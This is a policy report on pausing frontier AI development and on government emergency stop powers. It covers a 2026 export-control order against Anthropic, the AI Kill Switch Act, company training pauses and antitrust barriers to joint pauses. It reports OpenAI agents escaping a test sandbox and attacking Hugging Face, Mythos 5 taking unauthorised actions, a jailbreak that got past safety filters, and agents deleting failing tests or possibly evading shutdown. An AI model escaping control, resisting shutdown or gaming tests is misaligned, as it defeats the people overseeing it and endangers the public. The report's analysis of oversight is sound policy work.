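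Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The developer has an incentive to say yes, because it loses money every day it waits. A regulator has the opposite incentive, since the public would blame it for a disaster but might never notice the benefits of a model it held back. Independent auditors could judge whether a company had met a technical condition, but how much risk to accept is a political question. Altman and Brockman similarly leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Developers would also need clear rules for these decisions in a coordinated pausing scheme, where they all stop after one company's model fails a safety test.

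The rules should also cover what happens if nobody can agree. A short restriction based on a single alarm could end automatically unless officials renewed it, because most such alarms may be false. If several tests confirmed a danger, the restriction could continue until the developer showed it had solved the problem.

### Overhang and the risk of a sudden jump

Ending a slowdown may be dangerous even if the reasons for starting it were good. Hardware and methods can improve while companies are unable to use them fully, creating an overhang that lets AI advance suddenly when the restriction ends.

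The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument against a pause in 2023. In a passage that PauseAI quotes, Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all the extra computing power as soon as the pause ended, and AI might become far more capable before society could adapt.

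The effect is much smaller for a short pause. At the same rate, a given sum would buy about 15% more computing power after six months and 32% more after a year. But the stockpiled chips and better methods that Larsen warned of in 2023 might matter more than the falling price of hardware.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. Companies could discover better pretraining methods under a perplexity limit without using them in a frontier model. They could move chips back into research when a compute cap ended. If the slowdown were a deployment lag, they would already have more capable models waiting to be released.

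Slowing down can still gain time even if it creates an overhang. Suppose AI normally advances by one unit a month. During a 12-month pause, its capabilities stay the same, but researchers discover methods worth 6 units. If companies could use all of these methods as soon as the pause ended, AI would jump by 6 units and then advance at its usual speed. It would reach each subsequent level six months later than it would have without a pause. Society would have those six extra months, but would have to cope with six months' worth of progress almost at once.

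Regulators could avoid the sudden jump by lifting the pause gradually, an option Larsen and colleagues also mention. If they allowed 1.5 units of progress a month instead of the usual 1, the 6 extra units would be spread over a year, and people could test each new generation before the next arrived. Monitoring would have to continue after the emergency appeared to be over, when companies would be most eager to catch up and politicians might have lost interest.

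In response to Belrose, PauseAI proposes to restrict the relevant improvements in hardware as well, and to resume only when people know how to build safe AI. During the pause, it would still approve some training runs that developers could show were safe, so that researchers could keep learning from larger models. Limits on hardware would reduce the overhang but make the pause much broader, because other industries and scientists also benefit from better chips. PauseAI would also restrict improvements in methods, though it admits that these are harder to control because software is harder to trace than hardware.

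Pausing until AI is safe removes the danger of a sudden jump in capabilities only if the pause lasts that long. A new government might end it early, or a rival country might break the agreement, and the overhang would then be released before AI was safe. A longer pause could lead to a bigger jump.

Leicht argues against a full pause on the grounds that AI progress would later resume from a worse position. For example, a country that stopped could lose its lead over less careful rivals while chips and unused methods piled up at home. If the pause ended without any visible benefit, its supporters might find it much harder to get a second one when the danger was greater.

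This argument is strongest against a pause with no plan for using the time. It is weaker if companies stop to fix a known fault, or if a government uses the time to set up audits that continue afterwards. Pacing also avoids part of the problem because companies keep building and releasing models, so they have less unused progress to release at the end.

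## Giving governments the power to order an emergency stop

A government may have only hours to stop a dangerous model, too little time to set up a compute cap or an audit. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could stop a frontier model that quickly, using a law Congress had written for another purpose.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

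On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. According to a later court complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect a global kill switch.

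The government acted because a tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. David Sacks said that the tester was a trusted partner of both sides and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The government published no specific finding that would let outsiders judge who was right.

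Commerce relaxed the order in stages. It first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of gradual, evidence-based reopening.

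Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal-software platform on Fable 5, sued the federal government on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion also argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable came back eight days after Legion sued. Ordinary lawsuits can take much longer, so they offer customers little protection against a short stop.

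### Whether export law covers a running model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

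Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but uncertain, because it depends on what the government was treating as an export:

- **The model's weights.** These fit the law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous output.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and a model's answers might contain it. Whether this justifies cutting off every foreign user depends on how well the filters work.
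- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that Commerce's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

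The government can also get a company to hold back a model without ordering it to. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that same month at the government's request, under protest, although the arrangement relied only on voluntary agreements. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure for doing so. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

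### The ability to stop and the authority to stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping AI sound like an engineering problem when much of the problem is legal. Someone must have the technical means to interrupt the system, and someone must have the authority to use them. The law also has to settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about it.

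An escalator has a very simple stop mechanism, a red button that anyone may press. But when a man fell and became trapped on an escalator near Boston in February 2026, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, which was working, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

In June, Anthropic could technically switch its models off, but only for everyone at once. The Commerce Department claimed the authority to order a stop. The evidence was a jailbreak, and the two sides disagreed about how important it was. No independent body was responsible for settling the dispute.

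The next emergency came in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and some of its agents escaped to the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and defended its own systems without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at their source, but it took another four days to trace the attack to them. Until then, a government with full legal authority to stop the agents would not have known which company to order to do so.

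Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. The missing means of stopping the system were mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentage. The pattern suggests that a new legal power would help least with the systems that most worry supporters of a pause button, unless companies also built better ways to interrupt them.

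### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The department would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

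The bill applies to an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that used its models only internally would be exempt, however capable they were, and so would a startup in its first year of sales. The department would update the definitions every year, which could close these gaps.

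The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut a system down completely. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to an earlier version.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The term includes four kinds of event:

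- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

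After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could determine that such an incident had occurred and order any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had followed the order. Inspectors would then verify this, and the department would report to Congress.

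The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order. The higher fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion. The largest companies might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to switch off their best product. The department could also refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a court for other remedies.

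### What the bill would miss

Lieu described the bill as a response to a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But the bill's four kinds of incident must all happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July escape began during a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out.

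A lawyer could argue that the testing exemption does not cover the escape, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies. The exemption avoids discouraging thorough testing, and Congress could keep that benefit while stating that the exemption ends when a system escapes its test environment.

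The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either. Jailbreaking is misuse by people, and it can happen without the model resisting shutdown or pursuing an unintended goal. The misuse would count as a covered incident only if it involved unintended behaviour by the model and caused enough deaths or damage. The department would also have to wait for an incident, even if tests had already shown that a model was extremely dangerous.

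The bill is broad in other ways. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Minor cases like this are common, so companies might have to report many of them, and the department would have wide discretion over which to treat as emergencies. Its orders would have to be proportionate, which is the main protection against a drastic response to a small fault.

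The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other designs for a federal blocking power

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government act before an incident. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A preliminary finding would be enough for a provisional order. Provisional orders would last about 45 days and final orders up to 90 days, with the possibility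 of renewal, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which was based on a Reuters story. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

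Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, set a much higher standard. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

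Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court. The court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

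Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic trying to protect itself after the government had targeted it. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June. But the draft would have made it very hard to act on strong but incomplete evidence, which may be all anyone has in an emergency. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the section on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

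Six weeks later, Amodei proposed something closer to the FRONTIER Act. His November principles would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would make companies disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. In his view, the government should be able to block releases, internal use and training that "present an unacceptable risk to the public" (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Officials would have to follow a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The remaining principles cover embedded evaluators, the waiting period and the industry's overall rate of progress.

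| Design | Who decides | What justifies a stop | How fast | Appeal or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce | National security, with no published finding | About 90 minutes | Ordinary lawsuit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | As soon as practicable after an order | Request within 48 hours, answer within 5 days, appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order after a preliminary finding | Fast-tracked court cases |
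| Senate draft | Federal government | The model is unsafe | Not settled | Federal court |
| Anthropic's October draft | Federal court | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | After Commerce proves its case | The court rules before any stop |
| Amodei's November principles | Federal government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Not specified | A defined administrative process |

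The designs also differ on what states could do if the federal government failed to act. Anthropic's draft would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states may exceed, a position Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also have limited state laws, but in November Trahan outlined a version that would keep the more protective ones.

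### Stopping first or proving the case first

Anthropic's draft would make the public bear the risk while a court considered the evidence. The Kill Switch Act would make the company and its customers bear the cost of a stop while they appealed. Stopping first is better when

q × H > W

where q is the chance that the model is really dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would be expected to cause each day, and W is the daily cost of switching it off.

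Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million a day and a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm a day. Stopping the model before a court rules makes sense if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. If that chance was 20% and the court took ten days, waiting would cause an expected $2 billion of harm, while a ten-day shutdown would cost $500 million. But if a dangerous model would cause only $100 million of harm a day, the government should stop it before the ruling only if the chance is above 50%.

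This favours a fast order for the worst risks and a court hearing for lesser ones. It also assumes that officials estimate q honestly. An administration that wanted to punish a company could exaggerate the danger, and the company would lose money every day until someone overruled the decision.

An order that takes effect immediately but expires soon would limit this damage. If the order expired after ten days unless a court renewed it, a wrongful stop in the example would cost at most $500 million, while a 45-day provisional order could cost $2.25 billion. The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit, so a company might stay shut down until the department changed its mind or the appeals court ruled.

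### Political abuse and attacks on the switch

The June order shows why companies worry about abuse. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, and the jailbreak may have been as serious as Sacks said, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified without a published standard.

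A law could make abuse harder by requiring officials to publish their reasons as far as security allows, and to test rival models for the same fault. It could also send appeals to someone other than the official who gave the order. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress, but the first appeal goes to the department that gave the order.

Hackers are another threat. If the government could switch off every frontier model from one control room, a hostile state that broke into it could disrupt every hospital and bank that relied on those models. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department would instead send an order to the company, whose staff could confirm that it was genuine before carrying it out. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules.

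The model itself may be the attacker, and Perez warns that a sufficiently capable agent could work around an attempt to stop it. An agent might also be using several companies' computers at once, so stopping it in one place would leave it running in another. Perez therefore wants companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, and governments to have emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. If the developer had lost control, a cloud provider could still cut off the machines. The law should also provide for a stop that fails, for example by ensuring that essential services can run without AI.

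### Copies and successors

A government can order a company to shut down its own servers, but the company can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded or stolen. Officials are already debating whether to restrict Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Governments could use Perez's infrastructure powers to remove copies from large cloud providers, at least in countries that cooperated, but not from privately owned computers.

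An emergency power is therefore most useful before a model spreads. The leading American companies usually keep their weights private, so a government can still stop their newest models. A power that also covered unreleased models could prevent a company from publishing dangerous weights. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's principles would allow this, but the Kill Switch Act might not, because it requires an incident outside testing.

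A kill switch also leaves the developer free to train its next model, as the June order did with Anthropic. Losing the newest model might slow that work, but staff could use an older one instead, as they would under a waiting period.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a pause button because the commerce secretary could suspend development itself. But each order would cover one developer and require a finding about its model. To halt the whole industry, Commerce would have to make such findings about every leading company, including those whose models had shown no sign of danger. The act could be enough if one company had built something dangerous, but it is poorly suited to the worry that AI research as a whole is moving too fast. Measures like SB 27's compute cap would address that worry without waiting for an emergency.

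### Shutdown drills

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation: "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch." The Kill Switch Act would require companies to have such a switch but does not explicitly require them to practise using it. Another proposal is to hold regular shutdown drills, like the evacuation drills held in schools and offices.

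In a drill, the government would send an unannounced practice order. The company would confirm that the government had sent it, warn its customers, move them to an older model and shut down the new one on some of its servers. Inspectors would time each step and check that the company had preserved the records investigators would need. Some drills could include an agent working on several companies' systems, or one that tried to avoid being stopped.

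Practice matters because a stop can fail at any step. If a stop has six independent steps that each work 95% of the time, it will succeed only about 74% of the time. If drills raised the reliability of each step to 99%, the stop would succeed about 94% of the time.

Drills would cost money and could disrupt customers, particularly if a backup failed. A company could begin with a small share of its servers at a quiet time of day and expand the drills once the backups had proved reliable. Government officials would need practice too, for example in deciding on incomplete evidence, reaching the right person at a company late on a Friday, and agreeing on the conditions for restoring the model. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to work out much of this during a real shutdown.

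## Pauses by companies, alone and by agreement

A company can pause its own work without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, though each pause was short and covered only part of the company's training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause applied to reinforcement learning for the newest models it planned to release, while staff made the company's research environments more secure, tested them for weaknesses and expanded monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI then restarted some smaller training runs but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on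 hold until it had more evidence of alignment.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a similar pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was on the real internet.

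Despite OpenAI's repairs, its agents escaped from a sandbox again in September, and the company paused training a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

The delay that Amodei disclosed on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. But EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) that the delay applied only to pretraining and that Anthropic's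 other research continued.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay held back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two views are compatible, since six weeks could put Anthropic behind its competitors while doing little to slow AI as a whole.

### What outsiders could confirm

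Both companies asked METR to review the summer's incidents. Such a review can establish what the agents did, but it does not show how much training a company stopped or whether the company would otherwise have done that training at that time.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised this doubt about the November delay. One asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and be about to spend the next weeks on their later training, as it normally would. Another thought an employee would expose the company if the pause were fake. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the company's original schedule with records of chip use.

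Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He thought the companies had not yet used the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

### Why each company may prefer to continue

Axios compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The invented scores below combine profit and safety, and a higher score is better for the company that receives it.

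| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A continues** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

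A company might continue out of concern for safety, not only greed. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) notes that each company may think it is more careful than its rivals. One of StanislavKrym's commenters gives the example of a company that believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company gets there first, but only 60% if a rival does. To that company, stopping alone would seem to make the world more dangerous.

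The pauses of 2026 are consistent with this reasoning. Most of them responded to faults that the companies needed to fix anyway, and they were too short for a rival to gain much. A company may also benefit from looking careful. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. Amodei argues that responsible companies attract better staff, which pushes others to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join.

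Suppose a good reputation added 2 points to the score for pausing alone. A company whose rival continued would then prefer to pause, because it would get 2 instead of 1. But the rival would still get 5 by continuing, so only one of them would pause.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

A company can avoid pausing alone by making its pause conditional on the others pausing too. In the June essay, Favaro and Clark wrote of Anthropic that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its rivals at and near the frontier verifiably did the same. If A and B both made this offer, and each could immediately see what the other was doing, they would either both pause or both continue. They would choose to pause, because each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue.

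The offer is weaker than a promise, because Anthropic only "expects" that it would slow down. The offer also depends on which developers count as near the frontier. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers therefore count as near the frontier, an agreement among American companies alone would not meet Anthropic's condition.

### How verification and repeated dealings help

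Real inspectors might miss a company that secretly continued. Let d be the chance that they catch it, and suppose that its rival then goes back to work too, so that both get 1. The cheating company can expect

5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

A company gets 3 points from pausing honestly, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the detection rate, d, is above 50%. If the company also lost 2 points as a penalty when inspectors caught it, a detection rate above 33% would be enough to deter cheating. Inspection can therefore deter cheating without catching every case, especially if the penalties are large.

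Repeated dealings help because a company that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose that A and B choose again every month, and that neither ever trusts the other again after being cheated. Cheating brings 5 points in the first month and 1 in each later month, while pausing brings 3 every month. Let w be how much a company values next month's points compared with this month's, so that at w = 0.9 a point next month is worth 0.9 points now. Pausing is better if

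3 ÷ (1 − w) > 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

This is true when w is above 0.5, which should be easy for a company that plans years ahead. The requirement becomes much stricter if cheating is hard to detect or brings a larger reward:

| Reward for continuing alone | Time before the rival notices | w must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 month | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6 months | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1 month | 0.89 |
| 20 | 6 months | 0.98 |

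The reward for cheating could become very large as AI gets closer to recursive self-improvement, when a few months' lead might be decisive. If a company thought it could win a permanent lead, the threat of losing its rival's cooperation would no longer deter it. This is a reason to set up inspections early, while the temptation to cheat is smaller.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how a joint pause might operate in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

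1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find security flaws or develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
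5. The developers resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

During a pause, participating developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back research papers that might help others build such models. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether the research itself should stop. To restrict access, developers would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

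Unlike the six-month halt in the 2023 letter, this pause would begin only after a model failed a safety test, and it would not affect unrelated models. Alaga and Schuett do not say which test results should trigger the pause or how similar another model must be to be included. These choices would largely determine how drastic the scheme was. If "similar" meant any model of about the same size, one company's failed test could stop the whole industry. If it meant a model with the same design and training data, rivals might go on to develop models with the same danger.

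The scheme could take four forms:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
- **A pausing agreement.** Developers promise one another to stop under certain conditions.
- **A shared auditor.** One organisation tests the models of several developers, who agree to pause if any of the models fails.
- **A legal requirement.** The law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

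Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those experts may still disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

Companies have since adopted parts of the scheme. They test their models for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. METR somewhat resembles the shared auditor, since it has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have also paused individually.

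The scheme would become a joint one if the leading companies agreed to stop when a rival's model fails a test, but they have announced no such agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents. Pachocki's November proposal for common limits based on perplexity is closer to a joint scheme, and Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures. Each company would still adopt the limits on its own, and American law gives companies a strong reason to act separately.

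### Why a joint pause may be illegal in the United States

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits businesses from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for the agreement.

An agreement among competitors to limit output is a classic antitrust violation. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake less bread, customers would pay more, much as if the bakers had fixed the price. Felstead explains that a joint AI pause has the same form, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court that treated the pause as an agreement to limit output would not consider whether it made anyone safer.

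The features that would make a pause work would also make the agreement easier to prove. To trust one another, companies would want written commitments, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use all of these as evidence. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but companies would have less reason to rely on it.

The risk therefore depends on the form of the pause. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because a company that decides alone has made no agreement with others. A formal pausing agreement carries the most. Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend if each company signs its own contract with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A legal requirement would largely remove the problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

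Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

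Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and treble damages (three times the loss). If a six-month joint pause made a subscription worth $2 less per month to each of 10 million customers, they would lose $120 million, and the companies could owe $360 million.

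### The September lawsuit

The first case came on 18 September, less than three months after Felstead's article, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also cite the July employee letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

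The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their case looks difficult because the companies set no common date or limit. Amodei published a proposal, and the others expressed support. But the lawsuit supports Felstead's point that the mere prospect of being sued can discourage cooperation. Even if the companies win, lawyers may now advise executives to say less in public about slowing down together.

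### Guidance, an exemption or a legal duty

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, issue guidance on when they would judge a joint pause by the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

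In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A company could sincerely want both, though, since it might want permission to cooperate while it waits for Congress to pass a law.

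Congress could also create a narrow exemption. On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted one as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), would let companies exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay in training, testing or releasing AI, if the delay was meant to reduce certain serious risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement.

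The companies would first have to send the attorney general a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limits. If sued, the companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only for safety. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they were using the exemption as cover for reducing competition.

This would answer part of Felstead's concern, because companies could admit to coordinating a delay and still have a defence. They might still spend years in court proving that safety was their only purpose. The wording protects exchanges of information and assistance but doesn't expressly protect the agreement to stop, so a court might have to decide whether the exemption covers that agreement too. The notices would also be secret, making it harder for customers and smaller competitors to spot abuse.

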